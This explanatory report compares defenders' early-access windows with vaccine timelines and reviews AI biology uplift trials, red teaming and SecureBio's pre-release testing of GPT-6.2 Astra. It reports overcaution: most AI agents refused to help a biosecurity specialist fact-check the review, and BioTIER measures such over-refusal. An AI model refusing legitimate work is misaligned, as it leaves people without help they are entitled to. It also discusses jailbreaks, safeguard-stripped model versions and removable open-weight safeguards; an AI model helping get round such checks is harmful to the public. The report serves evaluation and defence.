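The first COVID-19 vaccine received authorisation 326 days after scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, according to *What will it take?* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The slowest vaccine that CEPI compared took 706 days. By the time the first was authorised, there had been about 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, according to Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, and both figures are probably too low.

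CEPI wants to cut vaccine development time to 100 days, which *The 100 Days Mission* measures from recognising a new pandemic threat to having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture. Most people would therefore still be waiting for a dose on day 100. CEPI's 2022 report also warned that this speed would carry risks, particularly to safety, that people would need to assess before a pandemic began.

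A large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since shown how difficult this is. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. Researchers had thought it rare and had given priority to its better-known relative, so no licensed vaccine existed for it, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains. The response went as follows:

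- **May 2026:** The World Health Organization (WHO) received the first reports of cases, and an international emergency declaration followed 12 days later. CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks.
- **24 July:** Researchers in the UK gave a Bundibugyo vaccine to the first volunteers, 80 days after the first reported case.
- **Late October:** A trial called Tumaini began testing in the affected region whether vaccination prevents the disease. It started with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the better-known Ebola virus.
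- **30 November:** The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus joined that trial, about 210 days after the first reported case.
- **Early 2027:** The researchers expect results, according to the WHO announcement in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026).

The early steps in developing the Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine were quick. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. By 23 July, the institute had produced about 620,000 doses, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). The vaccine used the same technology as Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, which had already been used in billions of doses.

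Another 129 days passed between the first volunteer's injection and the first use of that vaccine in the Tumaini trial, which is longer than the whole 100 Days Mission allows. If AI had eliminated all the work before the first injection, the vaccine would still have missed the target. Even Ervebo, which was already licensed and needed no new design, took almost six months to enter the trial.

The outbreak grew in the meantime. By 1 August, WHO had counted 3,748 cases, according to allAfrica's *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo* (2026). By 30 November, there were more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), and there was still no approved vaccine.

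Some of this delay was due to local conditions, and a wealthy, peaceful country might move faster. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Lurie and Kelland also describe weak disease surveillance and contact tracing, and a need for $128 million in emergency funding. None of these problems is mainly a shortage of scientific ideas, so a better AI model would not have solved them.

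CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) lists tasks that would remain after a successful trial, including getting regulatory approval, settling legal liability, deciding who gets the doses and preparing health services to give them.

Periods of early access look short beside these timelines:

| Period | Approximate days |
|---|---|
| SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 |
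| Project Glasswing's head start before the public release of Fable | 60 |
| First reported Bundibugyo case to first volunteer vaccinated | 80 |
| Best window in the software game with one flaw | 84 |
| CEPI's target for having a vaccine ready for authorisation | 100 |
| Best window in the software game with two flaws | 168 |
| First reported Bundibugyo case to a specific vaccine entering the Tumaini trial | 210 |
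| COVID-19 sequence to vaccine authorisation | 326 to 706 |

### Which defences fit into a head start

The periods in the table start from different events. A vaccine timeline begins when scientists identify a pathogen, whereas a head start begins when defenders get an AI model. At that point, defenders do not know which pathogen an attacker might choose, or whether there will be an attack. Even with a year of early access, they would not produce the right vaccine unless they guessed the pathogen correctly.

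Defenders can use the time to prepare for many possible pathogens. Gavi describes work on prototype vaccines for different families of viruses, which scientists could adapt once they knew the threat. Preparation of this kind helped in 2026, when CEPI activated six networks within three days of the emergency declaration. It had already set them up to cover laboratory work, manufacturing, trials and regulation. An AI model might help choose or design prototypes, but much of the preparation consists of contracts, trained staff and agreed procedures.

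Some biological defences are much closer to software patches. A DNA supplier can update its screening program, and an AI company can retrain its classifiers. Public health agencies can improve the programs that search genetic data for unusual pathogens. Defenders can build and test such updates on computers, so a head start of several weeks may be long enough. The updates still depend on adoption, and a better screening program doesn't help at a supplier that never checks its orders.

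AI can help design diagnostic tests, but laboratories still have to confirm that they work and factories have to make the kits. Unlike vaccines, masks and air filters do not need a clinical trial for each new pathogen, but production, installation and funding can still delay them.

Whether a defence is ready in time also depends on how long the attacker takes. If the attacker cannot begin without an equally good model, the condition is

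T_D ≤ W + T_A

where T_D is the time defenders need to put a defence into use after getting the model, W is the head start, and T_A is the time the attacker needs to mount an attack after getting a model of the same ability. With a 60-day head start and an invented figure of 120 days for the attacker, defenders have 180 days. That would be enough for a screening update that takes 90 days to build and install. It would not be enough for a vaccine at the fastest COVID-19 pace, even if defenders knew the pathogen from the start.

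The attacker's delay therefore gives defenders more time than the length of a pre-release suggests. But the condition is too generous if attackers can already make progress with an older model, as they do in the software game, where they take about 12 rounds instead of seven.

A defence that misses this deadline can still be valuable. If an outbreak doubles every two weeks and nothing else slows it, a vaccine that comes 60 days earlier would arrive when only about a twentieth as many people were infected. Early access can reduce the damage from an attack it cannot prevent, as long as the time saved before the outbreak leads to an earlier vaccine during it. The 2026 outbreak suggests that this is far from guaranteed, because 620,000 doses were ready months before the vaccine entered the Tumaini trial.

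### How a head start ends

An AI company can decide when to release its own model, but not when somebody else will build one that is just as good. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why others catch up in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They express the performance of a model, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the amount of money that a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h gives the amount of computation that this money buys, and f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from that computation. Chips become cheaper for the work they do, and training methods become more efficient, so both functions improve over time.

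In the data that Pilz, Heim and Brown cite, the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. This fits their main example, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At the same pace, an ability that first required a $1 billion training run would cost about $80 million after two years and about $6 million after four. The rates for large language models may differ.

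Improvements in AI let more people afford a given ability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because the largest developers can use them to build better models. These developers may therefore stay ahead even as their older abilities spread. Many also increase their spending faster than their rivals and keep their best methods secret.

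In the software game, staying ahead protects the defender. Biology may be different, because an attacker might need only a certain level of help, no matter how good the best models are. Once a cheap model reaches that level, defenders no longer have a head start on that ability, even if their model is several generations better. They can still use the better model to build defences, but the attacker can act before those defences are ready.

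An attacker may not have to train a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work, and anyone with suitable computers can then run these open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Zhang (2026) cites this estimate in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats it.

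In biology, the gap has sometimes been much smaller. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and leading Chinese open-weight models scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to show the full difference between them. Still, the results suggest that a lag of six months to a year in general ability doesn't guarantee the same lag in every dangerous skill.

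Attackers may gain less from the public release of a closed model than from the release of an equally good open-weight one, whose safeguards they can remove. If the closed model's safeguards hold, vetted defenders with an unrestricted version keep an advantage after the public release. If they get access two months before that release, and an equally good open-weight model follows six months to a year after it, their head start would last eight to 14 months.

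That is long enough for many screening updates and perhaps for some new diagnostic tests. The upper end is also longer than the fastest COVID-19 vaccine took, though defenders would have to pick the right pathogen. For slow defences, continued access after the public release may therefore be more useful than a few extra weeks before it.

The head start would be shorter if attackers got past the closed model's safeguards, stole its weights or obtained a similar model from a less careful company. Developers cannot take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, since users can copy and modify them without permission.

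## Trials of how much AI helps attackers and defenders

Most controlled trials of how much AI helps people with biology use novices to stand in for attackers, because the main fear has been that AI could replace the training a would-be attacker lacks. Chan and colleagues cite two early studies, an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in attack planning, that found no statistically significant effect.

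Two studies published in February 2026 used much better models, from mid-2025. AI helped novices do far better on computer tasks, but it helped them little, if at all, in a laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio, the universities of Oxford and Berkeley, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The study used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions on virology to long exercises that involved programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

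Participants with AI could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. The comparison group searched the web with AI summaries turned off.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

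Novices with AI beat those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat human experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On the eighth set, a long virology exercise, AI made no clear difference. Everyone doing it had received the key scientific paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost its usual advantage in finding the right source. That result is also hard to interpret because the models refused some requests and the instructions were missing a section.

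The study's 57 participants were split between different kinds of task, so the sample for each kind was smaller. Ten participants without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

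About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered participants. This is a concern for the models of mid-2025, but developers have since added much stricter biology classifiers, such as those on Claude Fable 5.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them worked at the research group Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

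Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five standard laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught laboratory safety but no methods, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

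The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

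Other results suggest that AI may give a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that a fivefold gain from those models, for those users, is very unlikely.

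A gain of 1.4 times per task could still matter a great deal over a whole attack. In the earlier six-step example, the same gain at each step made success 7.5 times as likely. The trial showed no such compounding, but it could hardly have done so with only nine people completing the central tasks.

Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one continuous project, none of which the trial required of participants.

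The models tested in the trial are already old. Four new models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict what people can do with the models. This would work only for models whose developers can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not protect against a dangerous open-weight model.

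*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly suggestive results from a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day laboratory task. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Staff helped participants who got stuck, and ten participants are too few to rule out chance.

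### Why results on a screen and at a bench differ

The gap between the studies comes partly from how they report results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio of success rates for growing cells is about 1.2, but the odds ratio is about 1.8. The table therefore uses ratios of success rates throughout.

| Study | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer tasks | 5% | 17% | 3.4 |
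| Hong and colleagues | Completed three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Succeeded in growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Completed the task at the first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Completed the task within two attempts | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |

Manual skill is one likely reason for the gap that remains. Text is a poor way to teach someone to handle living cells or recognise unhealthy ones. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

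Novices may also not know what to ask. Experts usually write test questions in precise terms, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Beginners are also less likely to spot a bad answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to order the right ones.

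These wrong recommendations came from the models' weak analysis, so a better model could improve lab results even if people's manual skills stayed the same. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make far fewer such mistakes, which is a reason to expect their result to become outdated quickly.

People in both studies also seem to have used AI poorly. On most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, the best model working alone outscored novices who had AI. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells. The AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

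These two studies are part of the evidence behind Chan and colleagues' view that AI helps mainly with digital work. The view is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring. Nobody has yet given the same people matching tasks on a computer and in a lab.

### Trials by AI developers

Developers have newer models to test, but most of their trials are small and assess only written plans. Anthropic described one in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release). Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

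The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical errors, so all of the protocols would have failed. Fewer errors bring a protocol closer to working, but on this evidence AI did not increase anyone's chance of success.

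Progress between models was uneven. In an earlier trial, users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of Opus 4.6, although they could spread the work over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview did slightly better working alone than with a human, averaging 4.0 errors over five attempts.

Anthropic's later tests give less information about uplift. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic asked five teams of three to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production, and all their plans had critical gaps. For Mythos 5.1 in September, biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. The Mythos 5.1 system card describes no new biology trial with an internet-only group. Impressions of uplift are weak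 evidence, since people in the Active Site trial changed their minds about AI's usefulness within weeks.

Amazon, working with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest planning trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial had 527 participants with limited scientific training, 139 of them in the biology part, and compared an unnamed, unreleased model with ordinary web search. One group planned with AI from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without AI on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

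Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, and only the radiological part reached Amazon's threshold for "material" uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and found in a second test that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

To meet the threshold, an improvement had to be at least a tenth of the scoring scale and pass a strict statistical test, for both new and revised plans. A model that greatly helped people to start a plan but not to revise one would have counted as harmless. The biology result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, consistent benefit for planners of this kind than against a moderate one.

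In November 2026, the AI company Reflection ran a narrower trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten novices used its new model, Beam, to write a plan, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release a single model, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone. Twenty people are also too few to detect a difference between the models unless it is very large.

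### The missing baseline

Developers rely much more on red teaming than on trials with a comparison group. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves uplift unmeasured. A typical red-teaming exercise ends once the model has produced something harmful. The red team rarely checks whether a user could act on the answer, or whether a motivated person could have done as well with a search engine.

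Amazon's results show why a baseline of people working without AI matters. Expert graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans written or revised with its help. A red team that saw only those plans might have reported a serious danger, yet they were not materially better than plans by people without AI. Red teaming without a baseline still gives a developer specific faults to fix, but measuring how much risk a model adds requires one.

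Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. They then define uplift as

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The AI-only group shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the model alone did about as well as the people using it, so those people seem to have contributed little.

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new and especially worrying ability. But in a small trial, an infinite U could easily be luck. If the success rate without AI were 6.6%, as it was in Active Site's internet group, a comparison group of six would have no successes about two times in three.

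They also recommend ratios because these allow comparison between tasks with different scoring systems. Ratios of test scores are less useful for judging whether AI's help to defenders offsets its help to attackers. The break-even rule requires the ratio by which AI changes the chance of a successful attack, and tripling a test score doesn't triple that chance. It is also unclear what score, if any, would count as success outside the test.

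Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical advice is more useful. Most researchers focus on avoiding false alarms, but in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase. They also warn that the strict correction Amazon used for multiple comparisons can cause trials to miss real risks.

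By this standard, the Active Site trial was large enough. With a 6.6% success rate in the comparison group, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect a fivefold increase. But a fivefold increase is very large. To offset it, defenders would have to stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A trial designed to detect only effects of that size could miss a doubling, which would still require defenders to stop half of those attacks.

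The choice of baseline also affects the answer. Hong and colleagues compared AI with today's internet, Reflection compared two models, and in the Mythos Preview tests Anthropic aimed to measure uplift over the tools of 2023. The last comparison comes closest to measuring AI's total effect, but participants can't easily forget what they have learned from AI since then. An internet-only baseline is also becoming hard to maintain. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the devices and the network, and four people in the internet group still reported using some AI to study.

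### What AI adds for defenders

No published trial appears to have compared how well biosecurity specialists with and without an AI model screen DNA orders, detect an outbreak or design a countermeasure. The evidence on how much AI helps defenders is therefore much weaker than the evidence on how much it helps attackers, which is itself thin.

The closest thing to a trial of how much AI helps defenders is an exercise in which Anthropic asked biologists to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. In the June 2026 version, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using AI. The pairs used Mythos 5 and produced strategies and protocols in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If a working day is eight hours, that would mean AI made the planning 20 to 48 times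 as fast.

No team worked without AI, so this speed-up is the graders' guess. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red teaming for the same missing baseline, but here it could exaggerate a benefit instead of a danger. The teams also produced only plans. Nobody tested whether the plans would protect a plant, and field tests would probably take much longer than 16 hours.

The exercise also tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Three teams had a biologist who specialized in plant disease, and three had a biologist who did not. Two of the teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task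 without the model.

Anthropic ran the exercise as a test of dangerous ability, and called the June result the strongest sign from any single test that the model might help a team develop new weapons without a leading specialist. The same result is also evidence that AI could help defenders, since more people could work on defences if generalists can do specialist work with AI.

This is also true of some trials about attackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word "uplift" can cover both beneficial and harmful gains. The Los Alamos trial, for example, used a common research procedure that is useful to legitimate scientists. But most people who build biological defences are not novices, so trials of novices are a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

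Experts might gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes and ask better questions, or less because they already know much of what it could tell them. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that people also miss more errors outside their own field. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that these will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

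### What a trial of both sides would compare

No published trial seems to measure attackers' and defenders' gains in the same units. Existing trials measure test scores, critical errors, completed tasks or estimated working days. So a defensive plan written 36 times as fast cannot be compared with a laboratory task that is 1.4 times as likely to succeed. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures both the usefulness and the risk of AI biology assistants, but without human participants.

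A common unit could be the share of simulated attacks that succeed. Researchers would give attackers a harmless stand-in task, give defenders the job of stopping or containing the simulated attack, and vary which side had AI. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Share of simulated attacks that succeed | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 10% | 6% |
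| Attackers with AI | 20% | 12% |

A trial of attackers alone would find that AI doubled their success rate from 10% to 20%, and a trial of defenders alone would find that AI cut successful attacks by 40%. AI's help to defenders offsets its help to attackers only if attacks succeed no more often when both sides have AI than when neither does. Here the rates are 12% with AI on both sides and 10% with AI on neither, so defenders gain a lot but just miss a full offset.

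To evaluate early access, the trial would also have to give defenders a head start. They would get the new model without safeguards, while attackers would begin with an older or public one. Most trials so far have instead given would-be attackers models with some or all safeguards removed. This is reasonable for estimating the worst case, but it leaves out the advantage that trusted access is meant to give defenders.

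Such a trial could cover only the quicker defences, like improving a screening program or looking for an outbreak in simulated health data. Researchers would also need to estimate how much damage each successful attack would cause, so that defences that limit an outbreak count too.

Researchers would also have to show that success at the stand-in tasks predicts success at the real ones. They can never check this directly for attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on a similar one. Defenders' work is easier to study because much of it can be tested safely and legally without stand-ins. For instance, researchers could randomly assign AI to some of the staff who review DNA orders and compare their error rates with those of the other reviewers.

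## Tests of unreleased models by outside biosecurity teams

The Active Site laboratory trial took more than a year, but a developer deciding whether to release its next model needs results within weeks. The developer can ask an outside biosecurity team to give the model fixed sets of questions and tasks and check what it refuses. These tests are quick enough that the developer can still change the model before release, but they measure the model on its own, without a novice using it.

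### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated versions, close to the ones OpenAI planned to launch. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began.

OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One version, called "railfree", had neither trained refusals nor classifiers for biology. Testers use it to find out what the model can do, since a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker might still reach. Another version could still refuse requests but had its classifiers switched off, so it showed what would happen if the classifiers failed. The rest had the full production safeguards that customers would encounter.

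The version with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. The human expert baseline is 21.6%. This version did about as well on a newer edition of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the result.

These scores leave out any question the model refused. If a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets 49 of the other 80 right, its score is 61%, not 49%. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but someone using the public version would run into them, so the score overstates how much help that person would get.

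GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio therefore saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The railfree version was also good at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers about them, an ability defenders could use too. The rebuilt tools reached 78% to 107% of the published performance.

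The most important finding was that the early version with classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous benchmark. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. In some cases the new model avoided the most dangerous part of a request but still gave help that the testers judged could carry over to harmful uses. After the testers reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request with the classifiers still off. The versions with production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

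### What the repair was worth

Ordinary customers would have encountered the fault only if the classifiers had let a dangerous request through. As an invented example, suppose the classifiers catch 950 of every 1,000 such requests. If the model refuses 2% of the remaining 50, it answers 49. If it refuses 90%, it answers five. The benefit of the higher refusal rate would be smaller if people who could fool the classifiers could usually fool the model too.

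The repair matters more for trusted access, where the developer may switch the classifiers off. Without the repair, a vetted user with the classifiers off would have had a model that almost never refused on this benchmark, and a hostile insider could have exploited it. SecureBio gives this as a reason to keep trained refusals as a separate layer. But the model would now also refuse a defender who needs help with the same subject to fix a weakness, so OpenAI would have to give that defender a different version.

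A 100% refusal rate on a benchmark is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model refuses all 100 test requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 3%. People trying to get past a safeguard will also phrase their requests differently than the testers did.

OpenAI might have found the problem without outside help. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer work. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra was different, because the model no longer refused something its predecessor had refused, even without a jailbreak. Safeguards can be lost from one model to the next, which is a good reason to test every new version.

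In the break-even rule, u × (1 − d) × (1 − r) ≤ 1, a repaired safeguard lowers u, the factor by which AI multiplies an attempt's chance of success. With perfect safeguards, u would be 1 for this model and there would be nothing to offset. If a repair lowered u from 2 to 1.5, defenders would have to stop a third of otherwise successful attempts instead of half. But the repair wouldn't raise d or r, the shares of attacks stopped and damage averted, because those depend on defences outside the AI company. In its account of the test, SecureBio reports a safer model but doesn't mention a DNA supplier, public health agency or vaccine developer building anything with GPT-6.2 Astra during those 22 days.

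### From a test score to a risk

A model that scores nearly three times as high as experts on virology questions does not necessarily make an attack much more likely. The gap between biosecurity test results and real-world risk is the main theme of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review by Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years.

In the Active Site trial, for example, models that did well on written tests gave novices little or no help in the laboratory. A VCT score is likewise evidence about the knowledge available to an attacker, but it does not measure the chance that an attack succeeds.

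The tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers and found that models had quickly reached top scores on the published biology benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, the scores can't show whether the latest one is more dangerous. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks nearly always miss many of the complications of real work, so it is hard to know how much risk a top score implies.

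In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions that are still useful. They used item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability. A question that every candidate gets right can't be used to rank them. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer helped distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but some still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

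That last result is a reason not to dismiss benchmarks altogether. A small rise in the average score could include a large rise on the few tasks that matter most. But a three-point gain on a 300-question test means nine more right answers, and they could all be on harmless points of detail. SecureBio's finding of no distinct jump is therefore reassuring about GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra, but much less reassuring about the total help either model could give.

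A high score on a hard task shows that the model can do it, but a low score is easier to misread. Testers may underestimate a model if they have little time to learn how to get the best from it, or if it refuses part of the test.

### BioTIER and the tracking of refusals

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, which would also make it useless to defenders. SecureBio built the BioTIER benchmark to measure both kinds of mistake. Fifteen PhD-level experts wrote its 542 prompts by hand, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and sorted them by how widely a model should answer them:

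| Type of prompt | Number | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Answer | Answer |

The benchmark's BioTIER-refuse score is the share of the 398 risky prompts that a model refuses, and its BioTIER-permit score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Both scores assume the user is a member of the public. A version for verified researchers should refuse only 249 of the risky prompts, so it would score 63% on BioTIER-refuse even if it behaved perfectly. The same score would be a serious failing in a public product if the prompts it didn't refuse included the highest-risk ones.

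SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious refused under 10% of the risky prompts, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Most models answered almost every harmless prompt, and none answered fewer than 75%. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Developers can therefore make a model safer without blocking much ordinary biology, though they may block some of the work closest to biodefence.

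Turner ran into this problem when using a group of AI agents to fact-check the review. Nearly every model refused some of the work because of the subject, and Turner eventually checked the manuscript by hand. This is only one case, but the user was a biosecurity specialist with a legitimate task.

No open-weight model refused even half of the risky prompts. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, compared with six months to a year in Epoch AI's older estimate. If SecureBio is right, a defender who gets a model two months before its public release has a head start of about six months over attackers who wait for an open-weight equivalent. Epoch AI's estimate would make it eight to 14 months.

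Developers keep adjusting safeguards after release, so a pre-release test can quickly become outdated. SecureBio reran its BioTIER benchmark on four leading models from different companies while writing its paper on the benchmark. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts had risen from 46% to 74%. Nearly all the new refusals came from classifiers rather than the model itself, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 had become less cautious, and Claude Opus 4.8 had hardly changed.

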